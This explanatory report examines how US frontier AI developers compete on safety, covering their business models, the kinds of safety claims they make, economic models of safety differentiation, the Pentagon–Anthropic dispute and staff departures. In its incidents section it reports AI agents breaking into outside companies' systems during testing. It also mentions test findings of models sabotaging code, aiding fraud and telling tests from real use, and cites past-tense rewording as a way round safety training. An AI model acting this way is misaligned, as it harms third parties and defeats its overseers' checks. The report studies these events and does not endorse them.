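# How US AI developers compete on safety, and why they warn about risk and ask for regulation

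## The developers, their audiences and what counts as a safety claim

A small number of US companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, staff, capital and political favour. Part of that competition concerns safety: how carefully each company tests its models, what it promises to do if one proves dangerous, and which laws it would accept. Unusually, the chief executives of some of these companies also tell the public that their products could cause a catastrophe. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI on 30 November 2026.

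A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its safety positioning is everything it says, promises and does to appear safer than its rivals, or safe in a different way. Risk messaging is narrower and covers only what a developer says publicly about the dangers of AI, including its own.

### The companies and how they earn their money

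OpenAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot ChatGPT and AI tools for businesses, and in 2026 it added advertising. It had about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers in the third quarter and lost $10.9 billion on operations, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic sells its Claude models mostly to businesses. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimates that businesses supply roughly 80% of its revenue. Most of that revenue depends on how much customers use the models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and also rents out cloud computing. Meta funds its Muse models with money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of his rocket company SpaceX, sells subscriptions to the chatbot Grok and rents out computing capacity.

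Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest rivals. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion, though the two have historically counted revenue differently, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* noted. In 2019 OpenAI changed from a non-profit into a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. This caused tension inside OpenAI over its direction, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the reasoning was that a company that built AI carefully could lower the risk from the whole industry, because rivals would copy its safety techniques and feel pressure to match its practices. He calls this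 a "race to the top". Amodei is a founder describing his own motives, and he published the piece eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

The rivals also do business with one another. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI's parent up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms extending into 2029. Anthropic also plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, and Google owns non-voting Anthropic shares, according to the commentator TheZvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (An S-1 is the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public.) Google therefore both loses customers to Anthropic and profits from its growth.

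Nvidia designs most of the chips that these companies use, so its sales depend on how fast the developers as a group build. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reported that shares in Nvidia and other AI suppliers fell in the autumn when investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion they had estimated. A rule that slowed the training of new models could cut Nvidia's orders, whichever developer the rule favoured.

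### What each audience can give or withhold

Developers address five audiences when they talk about safety: customers, employees, investors, governments and the public.

Customers bring revenue, and those who pay by use can withdraw it quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the company warned investors that large customers could cut or stop their spending. No single ChatGPT subscriber has that much influence over OpenAI, and more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing.

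Employees have scarce skills and can take them to a competitor. According to figures TheZvi took from the filing, Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee, so even a few departures could be expensive. Staff can also resign publicly, as the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon did in September with a post calling for a pause in AI development.

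Investors provide capital, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Those investors have limited control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares or decline to buy the next issue, but they cannot outvote the founders.

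Governments can buy, test or restrict AI systems, and they can exclude a supplier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, already evaluates some developers' models. The defence department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military use early in 2026. The public can vote and oppose new data centres. Anthropic told investors that changing attitudes to data centres could affect its access to electricity and water, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

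A company may describe the same danger differently to different audiences. In September Amodei told the general public that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might soon be able to take over the internet. In October his company, Anthropic, told investors in a filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, emphasised that statement, while TheZvi concluded that Anthropic was playing the danger down to sound like a normal company. Both readings have some support. The filing includes the warning, but it is 335 pages long, and its 93 pages on risks also cover losing key staff.

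### Five kinds of safety claim

Safety positioning consists of five kinds of statements, which differ in how an outsider could find out that one was wrong.

A product claim describes what a developer sells today. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it has strict guardrails and "trusted access" programmes designed to block misuse of Claude for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Customers and outside researchers can try to get past such safeguards, and Anthropic conceded in the same filing that some people might succeed.

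Published test results describe how a model behaved under set conditions. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* noted that Anthropic's own research has found that advanced AI systems sabotaged code, helped with fraud and manipulated information in controlled tests. These results reflect badly on the industry, which is some reason to believe them, but the developer chose which tests to run and which results to publish.

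Promises concern future conduct, so they can only be checked later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay in which he called for slower progress, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as a developer's employees. On 30 November he said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would extend the delay if safety work had not gone far enough by January. The wording of a promise also matters. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

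Developers make their most elaborate promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. The developer names a capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. It sets a threshold, tests new models against it, and commits to stronger security against theft, tighter limits on use, or no release if a model crosses it. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The developer writes the policy, usually judges its own compliance, and can change the text. Anthropic did so early in 2026, when it dropped its promise to unilaterally hold back a new model if it did not know how to make that model safe (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their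 Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*).

Warnings are claims about danger. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is hard to refute, because even if no such attack has happened by September 2027, a swarm might still have been capable of one. It also matters whether a warning is voluntary. Amodei chose to give his, whereas securities law requires a company that sells shares to disclose what could go wrong. Long lists of risks are common in such filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but SpaceX's list took up only 38 pages, by the count in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from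 runaway AI*.

The fifth kind is a position on law. In his November essay Amodei asked for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and a power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system's intelligence could exceed that of humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). President Trump had by then dismissed the case for new AI rules, and a company risks little by supporting a law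 that has no chance of passing. Its actions once a legislature takes up an actual bill are better evidence of its position.

### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

The word "safety" covers two kinds of protection. Private safety protects the buyer by ensuring that the model gives reliable answers and does not leak the customer's data. Public safety protects people outside the transaction, for example by preventing attacks on third parties or a loss of human control over an AI system. Some measures serve both, since a model that follows instructions faithfully is more useful to its buyer and less likely to harm a stranger. Other measures improve one but weaken the other. For example, storing customers' conversations to catch attackers protects the public but reduces customers' privacy.

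A serious failure of public safety can go unnoticed by a developer's customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. The harm fell on Hugging Face, and a firm that used ChatGPT that week to draft contracts had little reason to notice. OpenAI's revenue for the quarter that began that month was nearly 50% higher than in the quarter before. New models and price cuts helped, so the figure does not prove that customers were indifferent, but it does show that such a failure can coincide with a record quarter.

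Disclosure rules have a similar gap. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Harm to outsiders matters to shareholders to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost business for the company. A company may also face some of these consequences for harm caused by another developer. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models had caused no harm.

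### The incidents of 2026 and the questions they raise

That summer most of the leading developers had safety incidents, which KTVU lists by date. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was behind the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had detected a week earlier. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. In the case listed for 5 August, Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Ten days later OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had concerns. The break-ins all happened during testing, so even a model that no customer has bought can harm outsiders. The list includes no xAI model, which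 could mean better containment or less disclosure.

Amodei wrote in September that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which is a call for common standards. In the same essay, he said Anthropic aims "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". These two aims are compatible only if competition leads rivals to catch up on safety, and whether it does is an empirical question.

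Three questions recur throughout the rest of the subject. Does safety differentiate developers, so that one known for it wins customers, staff or capital that it would not otherwise have had? Does it coordinate them, so that one company's promise leads the others to make and keep the same promise? And why would a company ask the government to regulate it? *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, addressed the last question by examining what the companies had to gain, focusing on the midterm elections and the coming share sales. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei's most detailed request for regulation came after Anthropic had sold its shares, so the sale cannot be the whole explanation. But a listed company may still have commercial reasons to ask for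 regulation, because it has a share price to protect and a new law would also bind its rivals.

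## When safety can set one developer's product apart

A developer can win customers through safety only if buyers can tell which product is safer and care enough to choose it. Economists have studied this problem for ordinary goods since the 1970s, and their models help identify which kinds of AI safety can win customers.

### Quality and taste

Companies can make their products different in two ways, which Nilssen's university lecture notes, *Product differentiation*, distinguish by whether buyers agree on what is best. Horizontal differentiation concerns taste, so buyers disagree about which product is better, as they do about colours or the location of a shop. Vertical differentiation concerns quality, so all buyers would rank the products in the same order, but some would pay more than others for the better one. A chatbot's tone is a matter of taste, since some people want warmth and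 others want short answers. Data security is a matter of quality, since no customer wants a model that leaks confidential files, though a law firm would probably pay more than a student to avoid one.

Two companies whose chatbots differ in tone can charge the same price, and each will keep the customers who prefer its tone. If everyone agrees that one chatbot is better, the other company can sell only by charging less.

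*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) models a monopolist selling to buyers who differ only in how much they value quality. The monopolist offers several versions of a product and deliberately lowers the quality of the cheaper ones, so that the buyers who value quality most will pay more for the best version instead of switching. A developer could sell private safety this way by offering its strongest data protection only in an expensive plan. The method works badly for public safety, because an attacker who uses the cheap version harms the same strangers as one who uses the expensive version.

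### A market with two firms

An example with invented numbers shows what changes when a second firm competes. Each buyer takes one product and values each unit of safety at *t*, which is spread evenly across buyers from 0.5 to 1.5. One firm offers 20 units of safety and the other offers 10, and neither has production costs. A buyer's net benefit is *t* times the product's safety, minus its price.

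The safer firm charges *P* and its rival charges *p*. A buyer is indifferent when 20*t* − *P* = 10*t* − *p*, which means *t* = (*P* − *p*)/10. Everyone with a higher *t* buys the safer product. The values of *t* cover a range of exactly 1, so the safer firm's market share is 1.5 − (*P* − *p*)/10 and its rival's is (*P* − *p*)/10 − 0.5. Each firm chooses the price that maximises its revenue, given the other's price. For the safer firm that price is *P* = (15 + *p*)/2, and for its rival it is *p* = (*P* − 5)/2. Both equations hold only when *P* is 8.33 and *p* is 1.67. At those prices, buyers with *t* above 0.67 choose the safer product, which gives the safer firm five sixths of the market.

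Now suppose both firms offer 20 units. Buyers see no difference and take the cheaper product. Each firm can win the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so they undercut each other until both prices reach zero. Both firms therefore gain from a difference in safety, including the one with the worse product.

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set prices. Buyers have the same tastes but different incomes. When two firms enter, one chooses the highest possible quality and the other chooses a lower one, because similar products would force both to cut their prices.

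This is a problem for the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for. In the example, the less safe firm would lose money by catching up but gain by cutting its safety from 10 to 5. The safer firm could then charge 12.50, and the less safe firm could raise its price to 2.50 and still keep a sixth of the buyers. Shaked and Sutton do find a race to the top when three or more firms compete and the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. But all the firms then make no profit, and if entry costs even a little, the third firm stays out. They also assume that high quality costs no more to produce than low quality, whereas safety testing takes staff, computing power and time.

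The real market is less extreme. Frontier developers' products also differ in capability and tone, so a developer can match a rival's safety without making their products identical and starting a price war.

### Why buyers underpay for public safety

In the example so far, all of a product's safety protects its buyer. If only a fifth does and the rest protects strangers, buyers who care only about their own protection compare 4 units of safety with 2. The gap between the products shrinks from 10 units to 2, and prices fall to a fifth of their earlier level. Market shares stay the same, so each firm's revenue also falls to a fifth.

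| Case | Safer firm's price | Rival's price | Safer firm's revenue per 100 buyers | Rival's revenue per 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of 20 and 10, all of it valued | 8.33 | 1.67 | 694 | 28 |
| Safety of 20 and 5, all of it valued | 12.50 | 2.50 | 1,042 | 42 |
| Equal safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety of 20 and 10, one fifth valued | 1.67 | 0.33 | 139 | 6 |

The change also affects what the safer firm will build. Suppose it could add one more unit of safety at a cost of 40 for every 100 buyers in the market. If buyers value all of it, revenue rises by about 69, and the firm adds the unit. If buyers value only a fifth of it, revenue rises by about 14, and the firm does not. The unit is worth about 90 in both cases if strangers value their protection as highly as buyers value theirs, but the firm earns revenue from only most of the benefit to buyers and none of the benefit to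 strangers.

Even a buyer who worries about AI-assisted attacks has little reason to pay for public safety. One purchase barely changes the chance of an attack, and the buyer would get the same protection if other customers paid for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that legal liability for AI harms remains unclear. It gives the example of intimate images that someone makes with AI without the victim's consent. The customer and the developer can agree on a price without considering the harm to the victim.

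The one-fifth share is invented, and the real share will vary. For example, a bank that fears a scandal may care more about harm to outsiders than a private subscriber does. Finding out how much customers have rewarded safety requires evidence of their behaviour, not a model.

A developer that sells through other businesses can earn too little even from private safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI in a customer chatbot. In the basic version of the model, if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, it harms the agency's reputation but not the developer's. The agencies will therefore pay more for a safer AI. Competition also leads them to invest more in safety themselves than would maximise the industry's total profit.

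However, the developer chooses its safety investment before it negotiates its fees, and the negotiation gives it only part of the benefit. With subscription fees, its share depends on its bargaining power, so a developer with half the bargaining power considers only about half of its customers' gains when deciding how much to invest. The share is smaller still when the developer charges by usage, as Anthropic mostly does, because usage fees raise customers' costs and lead them to use the AI less. Tsoy derives these results from theory, without market data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The developer would ignore an accident that harmed a stranger and cost the agency nothing, unless it faced a fine. Tsoy finds that higher fines increase safety investment but reduce profits.

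### Buyers who cannot check

All of this assumes that buyers know how safe each product is. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to describe what can happen when they don't. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", offer a price based on average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who withdraw them, and the average quality of the cars still for sale falls. In the two-firm example, buyers who can't tell which product has 20 units of safety and which has 10 will expect 15 from each. They treat the products as identical, so prices fall to zero and the safer firm earns nothing for its extra care.

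Drivers eventually discover a bad car's faults, but in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni described goods and services whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Economists call these credence goods. A driver, for example, may never learn whether the part a mechanic replaced was broken. AI safety is similar. After a year without an incident, a customer cannot tell whether the model was safe or whether nobody tried to misuse it. The developer may not know either, so it can honestly make a safety claim that is wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that nobody can yet give a robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

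Buyers in this position pay according to a firm's reputation for safety. If they believe that one firm offers 20 units of safety and the other 10, the firms will charge 8.33 and 1.67, even if those beliefs are wrong. The first firm could let its safety slip to 10 and collect the same revenue until buyers found out, and a firm that became safer without buyers noticing would earn nothing extra.

Sellers of other goods have exploited such ignorance. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a paper on how companies bill for language models, cites carmakers that falsified emissions data and tobacco companies that manipulated scientific studies. Emissions closely resemble public safety, because drivers don't measure them and suffer little of the harm. The paper also notes that smaller sellers of language models have less reputation to lose. By the same reasoning, a large developer has more reason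 to be careful, at least about failures likely to become public.

Disclosure helps buyers up to a point. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026), participants could make decisions themselves or delegate them to AI systems, some of which were poor. Without information about the systems, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. When the researchers showed each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, participants chose better systems, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor ones. Yet even participants who saw both accuracy and data quality delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Safety is harder to judge than quality was in this experiment, because participants could observe a system's quality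 after using it.

Buyers may not trust a seller even when they can check its service. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulated markets in which AI agents played both expert sellers and their customers. Even when customers could verify the service, none approached an expert. One reason was that most experts set prices that made the cheaper treatment more profitable. Experiments with people have also often failed to produce the steady trade that theory predicts. Simulated AI agents are a weak guide to corporate customers, but the result suggests that buyers consider a seller's incentives as well as what they can verify. A developer can try to reassure them with a costly signal, an action that a less careful company could not afford to copy.

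### Three hard cases

Developers present refusing requests as safety, but buyers disagree about what a model should refuse, so a stricter model doesn't fit the idea of a better product at a higher price. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation that put questions related to suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three consistently declined to give instructions for dangerous acts and answered factual questions that carried little risk, but they differed on medium-risk questions, such as the easiest way to buy a firearm in the US. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager may want it to refuse that question, while a hunter wants an answer. On such questions, a stricter model suits some buyers and not others. Only clear mistakes, such as refusing a harmless request, make a model worse for every honest buyer. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that the public is safer. Researchers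 have got past safety training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense, so a strict model may annoy honest customers without stopping a determined attacker.

Competing on safety is even harder when a developer withholds a model from sale. When OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could not reward the decision by buying the model. In the two-firm example, if the safer firm withdrew its product, its rival could raise its price from 1.67 to 7.50, sell to three quarters of buyers and earn about 20 times as much. A real developer usually keeps selling its older models, so it loses less. Its caution may also improve its reputation and help those sales, but only if buyers believe it delayed the model for safety rather than because of a technical problem or a shortage of computing power. Withholding models from sale would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened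 during testing.

A model may also be safer because it is less capable. A weak model cannot help anyone break into a well-defended server. Buyers agree in ranking such a model low, because it also does less of what they want. Its safety will disappear as the developer improves it, unless the developer adds safeguards. An outsider would therefore have to compare models of similar capability to judge which developer takes more care. Developers can sometimes remove only the dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Most customers would not need that knowledge, though some biologists might.

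### Whether safety makes a model more useful

If safety makes a model more useful, a developer can sell both together. Customers want a model that follows instructions and does not embarrass them, and Bengio and colleagues argue that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. They also cite a study in which language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The original models were both safer and more useful for users who wanted correct answers, though users who wanted company might still have preferred the warmer ones. Both groups of models had similar scores on standard tests, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have missed the difference.

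Others hold that developers must give up some usefulness to gain safety. Training a model to be safe can make it worse at other tasks, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax". Safeguards against cyberattacks can also make a model less useful to security specialists, who ask many of the same questions as attackers when they test a company's defences. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

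Tsoy's model suggests how both views can be right. It describes a business's cost for each unit it produces with AI as *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the amount of effective safety training data and *β* measures how quickly the AI model learns from it. The first term, *a*, is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including any usefulness the business gives up for safety. The second term is the extra cost of a model that falls short of this ideal, for example by refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. More data reduces that extra cost, and if *β* is 0.5, four times as much data halves it. Safety and usefulness can improve together while a developer is correcting such mistakes, but once it has corrected them, more of one means less of the other.

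Tsoy assumes, without testing, that additional safety training does not reduce usefulness. The "perfect" balance in the model is also the one that minimises the business's own costs. If harm to strangers costs the business nothing, that balance will leave them less protected than they would choose to be, however much safety data the developer collects.

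## What customers, employees and investors have rewarded

Giving up a more capable product, a salary or a higher return for safety is better evidence that someone values it than saying that it matters. Economic theory suggests that customers will pay to protect themselves, but much less to protect strangers.

### Customers' opinions and purchases

In spring 2025, the polling company Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 US adults, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. The poll measured opinions about the law, not about what to buy. Someone who supports such rules can sensibly keep using the most capable chatbot, since one purchase changes so little.

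Businesses spend more on AI than most individuals do, so their choices matter more to a developer. *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (The Tech Portal, 2025) puts Anthropic's 2025 share of business use of AI models at 32%, ahead of OpenAI's 25% and Google's 20%, and its share for coding at 42%. The article doesn't cite a survey, but its figures match those published that July by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveyed 150 technical decision-makers. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists Menlo among Anthropic's investors, so the firm profits when Anthropic looks successful. Only 11% of Menlo's respondents had changed supplier in the previous year.

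Safety does not explain those shares well. Anthropic has presented itself as the careful developer since 2021, yet OpenAI still held half of the business market in 2023. Anthropic overtook it after releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were good at programming. Over that period, its models changed much more than its reputation for safety. If customers generally preferred a safer supplier, Anthropic's share should also have risen for every kind of work, not coding in particular.

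Later sales fit the same explanation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, and much of it came from customers who use its models for coding, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. During that year Anthropic weakened its safety framework and disclosed Claude's break-ins. Sales might have grown faster otherwise, but any customer losses were too small to stop the growth.

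Private safety is harder to separate from coding performance. A programming tool that deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and bad at its job, and a business that chooses Claude because it makes fewer such mistakes is paying for safety, even if it doesn't describe the purchase that way. The Tech Portal also reported that Anthropic had attracted customers in industries with strict compliance rules. A supplier's reputation for caution may help managers there justify the purchase. A clean test of whether safety attracts customers would need them to choose between models of equal price and ability but different safety records.

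### The Pentagon dispute

The US defence department began using Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic that July. In September the two sides began negotiating over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department insisted on being free to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic later told a court that it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

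Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, should make operational decisions. But he argued that current frontier models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reported. That is partly an argument about the customer's own safety, since an unreliable weapon also endangers the army that uses it. His objection to surveillance concerned people who were not party to the contract.

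On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms or risk losing its government contracts, according to *ABD'de mahkeme, Trump yönetiminin Anthropic'i "güvenlik riski" ilan etmesini hukuka aykırı buldu* (Aydın, 2026). MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that Hegseth also proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology. Amodei refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

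OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the night of Trump's order. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, while allowing all lawful uses. OpenAI had tied its limits largely to existing law, whereas Anthropic wanted its two prohibitions to apply even to lawful uses. Critics doubted that OpenAI's wording would restrain the department. Within days, OpenAI and the department added more explicit terms on surveillance, and Altman conceded the deal had looked opportunistic.

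Some ChatGPT users reacted immediately by uninstalling the app. Sensor Tower, which sells estimates of app use, estimated that US uninstalls rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

These percentages are large, but they compare single days. An increase of 295% means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, which is still a small share of users if very few people delete the app on a normal day. People who delete the app may also keep their subscription or reinstall it. Months later, OpenAI still had about 100 million paying customers.

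The episode suggests that some consumers will act on a dispute about surveillance and weapons when the alternative is free and easy to download. It doesn't show how many of them were motivated by safety. Some may have opposed Trump or the war with Iran, which was about to begin, and others may have first heard of Claude through the news. Leaving ChatGPT over surveillance also doesn't show that a user would pay for other kinds of safety, such as better safeguards against biological weapons.

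Government agencies also differed in how they treated safety. In June the administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because users might get past their safeguards. It lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on protections with the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. Within four months, the same government had punished Anthropic for restricting the government's own use of Claude too much, and had restricted the company's newer models because the safeguards that protected the government from other users seemed too easy to get past.

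### The court cases

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had designated it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, given it no proper notice or hearing, and gone beyond what the law allowed. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings are hidden. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. Her order does not require the government to buy anything from Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

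In the second case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, upholding the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not question Anthropic's intentions but held that only a supplier's conduct matters under the law. The judges reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the contract allowed (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That reasoning could apply to any developer that builds refusals into its models.

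The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude, although other federal agencies may use it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that government contractors who rely on Claude could break their contracts or lose access to a service they need. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

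Anthropic claims that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Because the company is suing over its losses, it has reason to give a high estimate. Even so, it gave up real sales to keep the two restrictions, which makes them more credible than a statement of principle would. Anthropic could also afford the loss better than most suppliers, since it had about $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of it from other customers.

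### Employees

Several OpenAI employees have made large sacrifices for their views on safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned, said that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the Pentagon agreement.

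Anthropic has also lost staff who were worried about AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote publicly about how hard it was to act on one's values. Jacob Coxon, who wanted a pause in AI development, resigned in September. Someone who thinks no company should build these systems yet has little reason to stay at even the most careful one. A reputation for safety may therefore attract the employees who are most likely to resign when a company disappoints them.

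SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Safety could explain part of the retention gap with OpenAI, but DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff without making safety so central to its public identity. The movement of engineers may also partly reflect Anthropic's growth, since a fast-growing company hires more people from every rival.

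Money has since become a much stronger reason to stay. Investors valued Anthropic at about $180 billion in late 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed a year later. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) predicted that the listing would make thousands of people millionaires on paper. Employees who leave usually give up shares they have not yet earned, so a low number of departures in 2026 would be weak evidence of loyalty to Anthropic's mission. Departures after the listing should be more informative, because employees who have sold shares are freer to resign on principle. Holders may be able to sell up to 303 million previously restricted securities from 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

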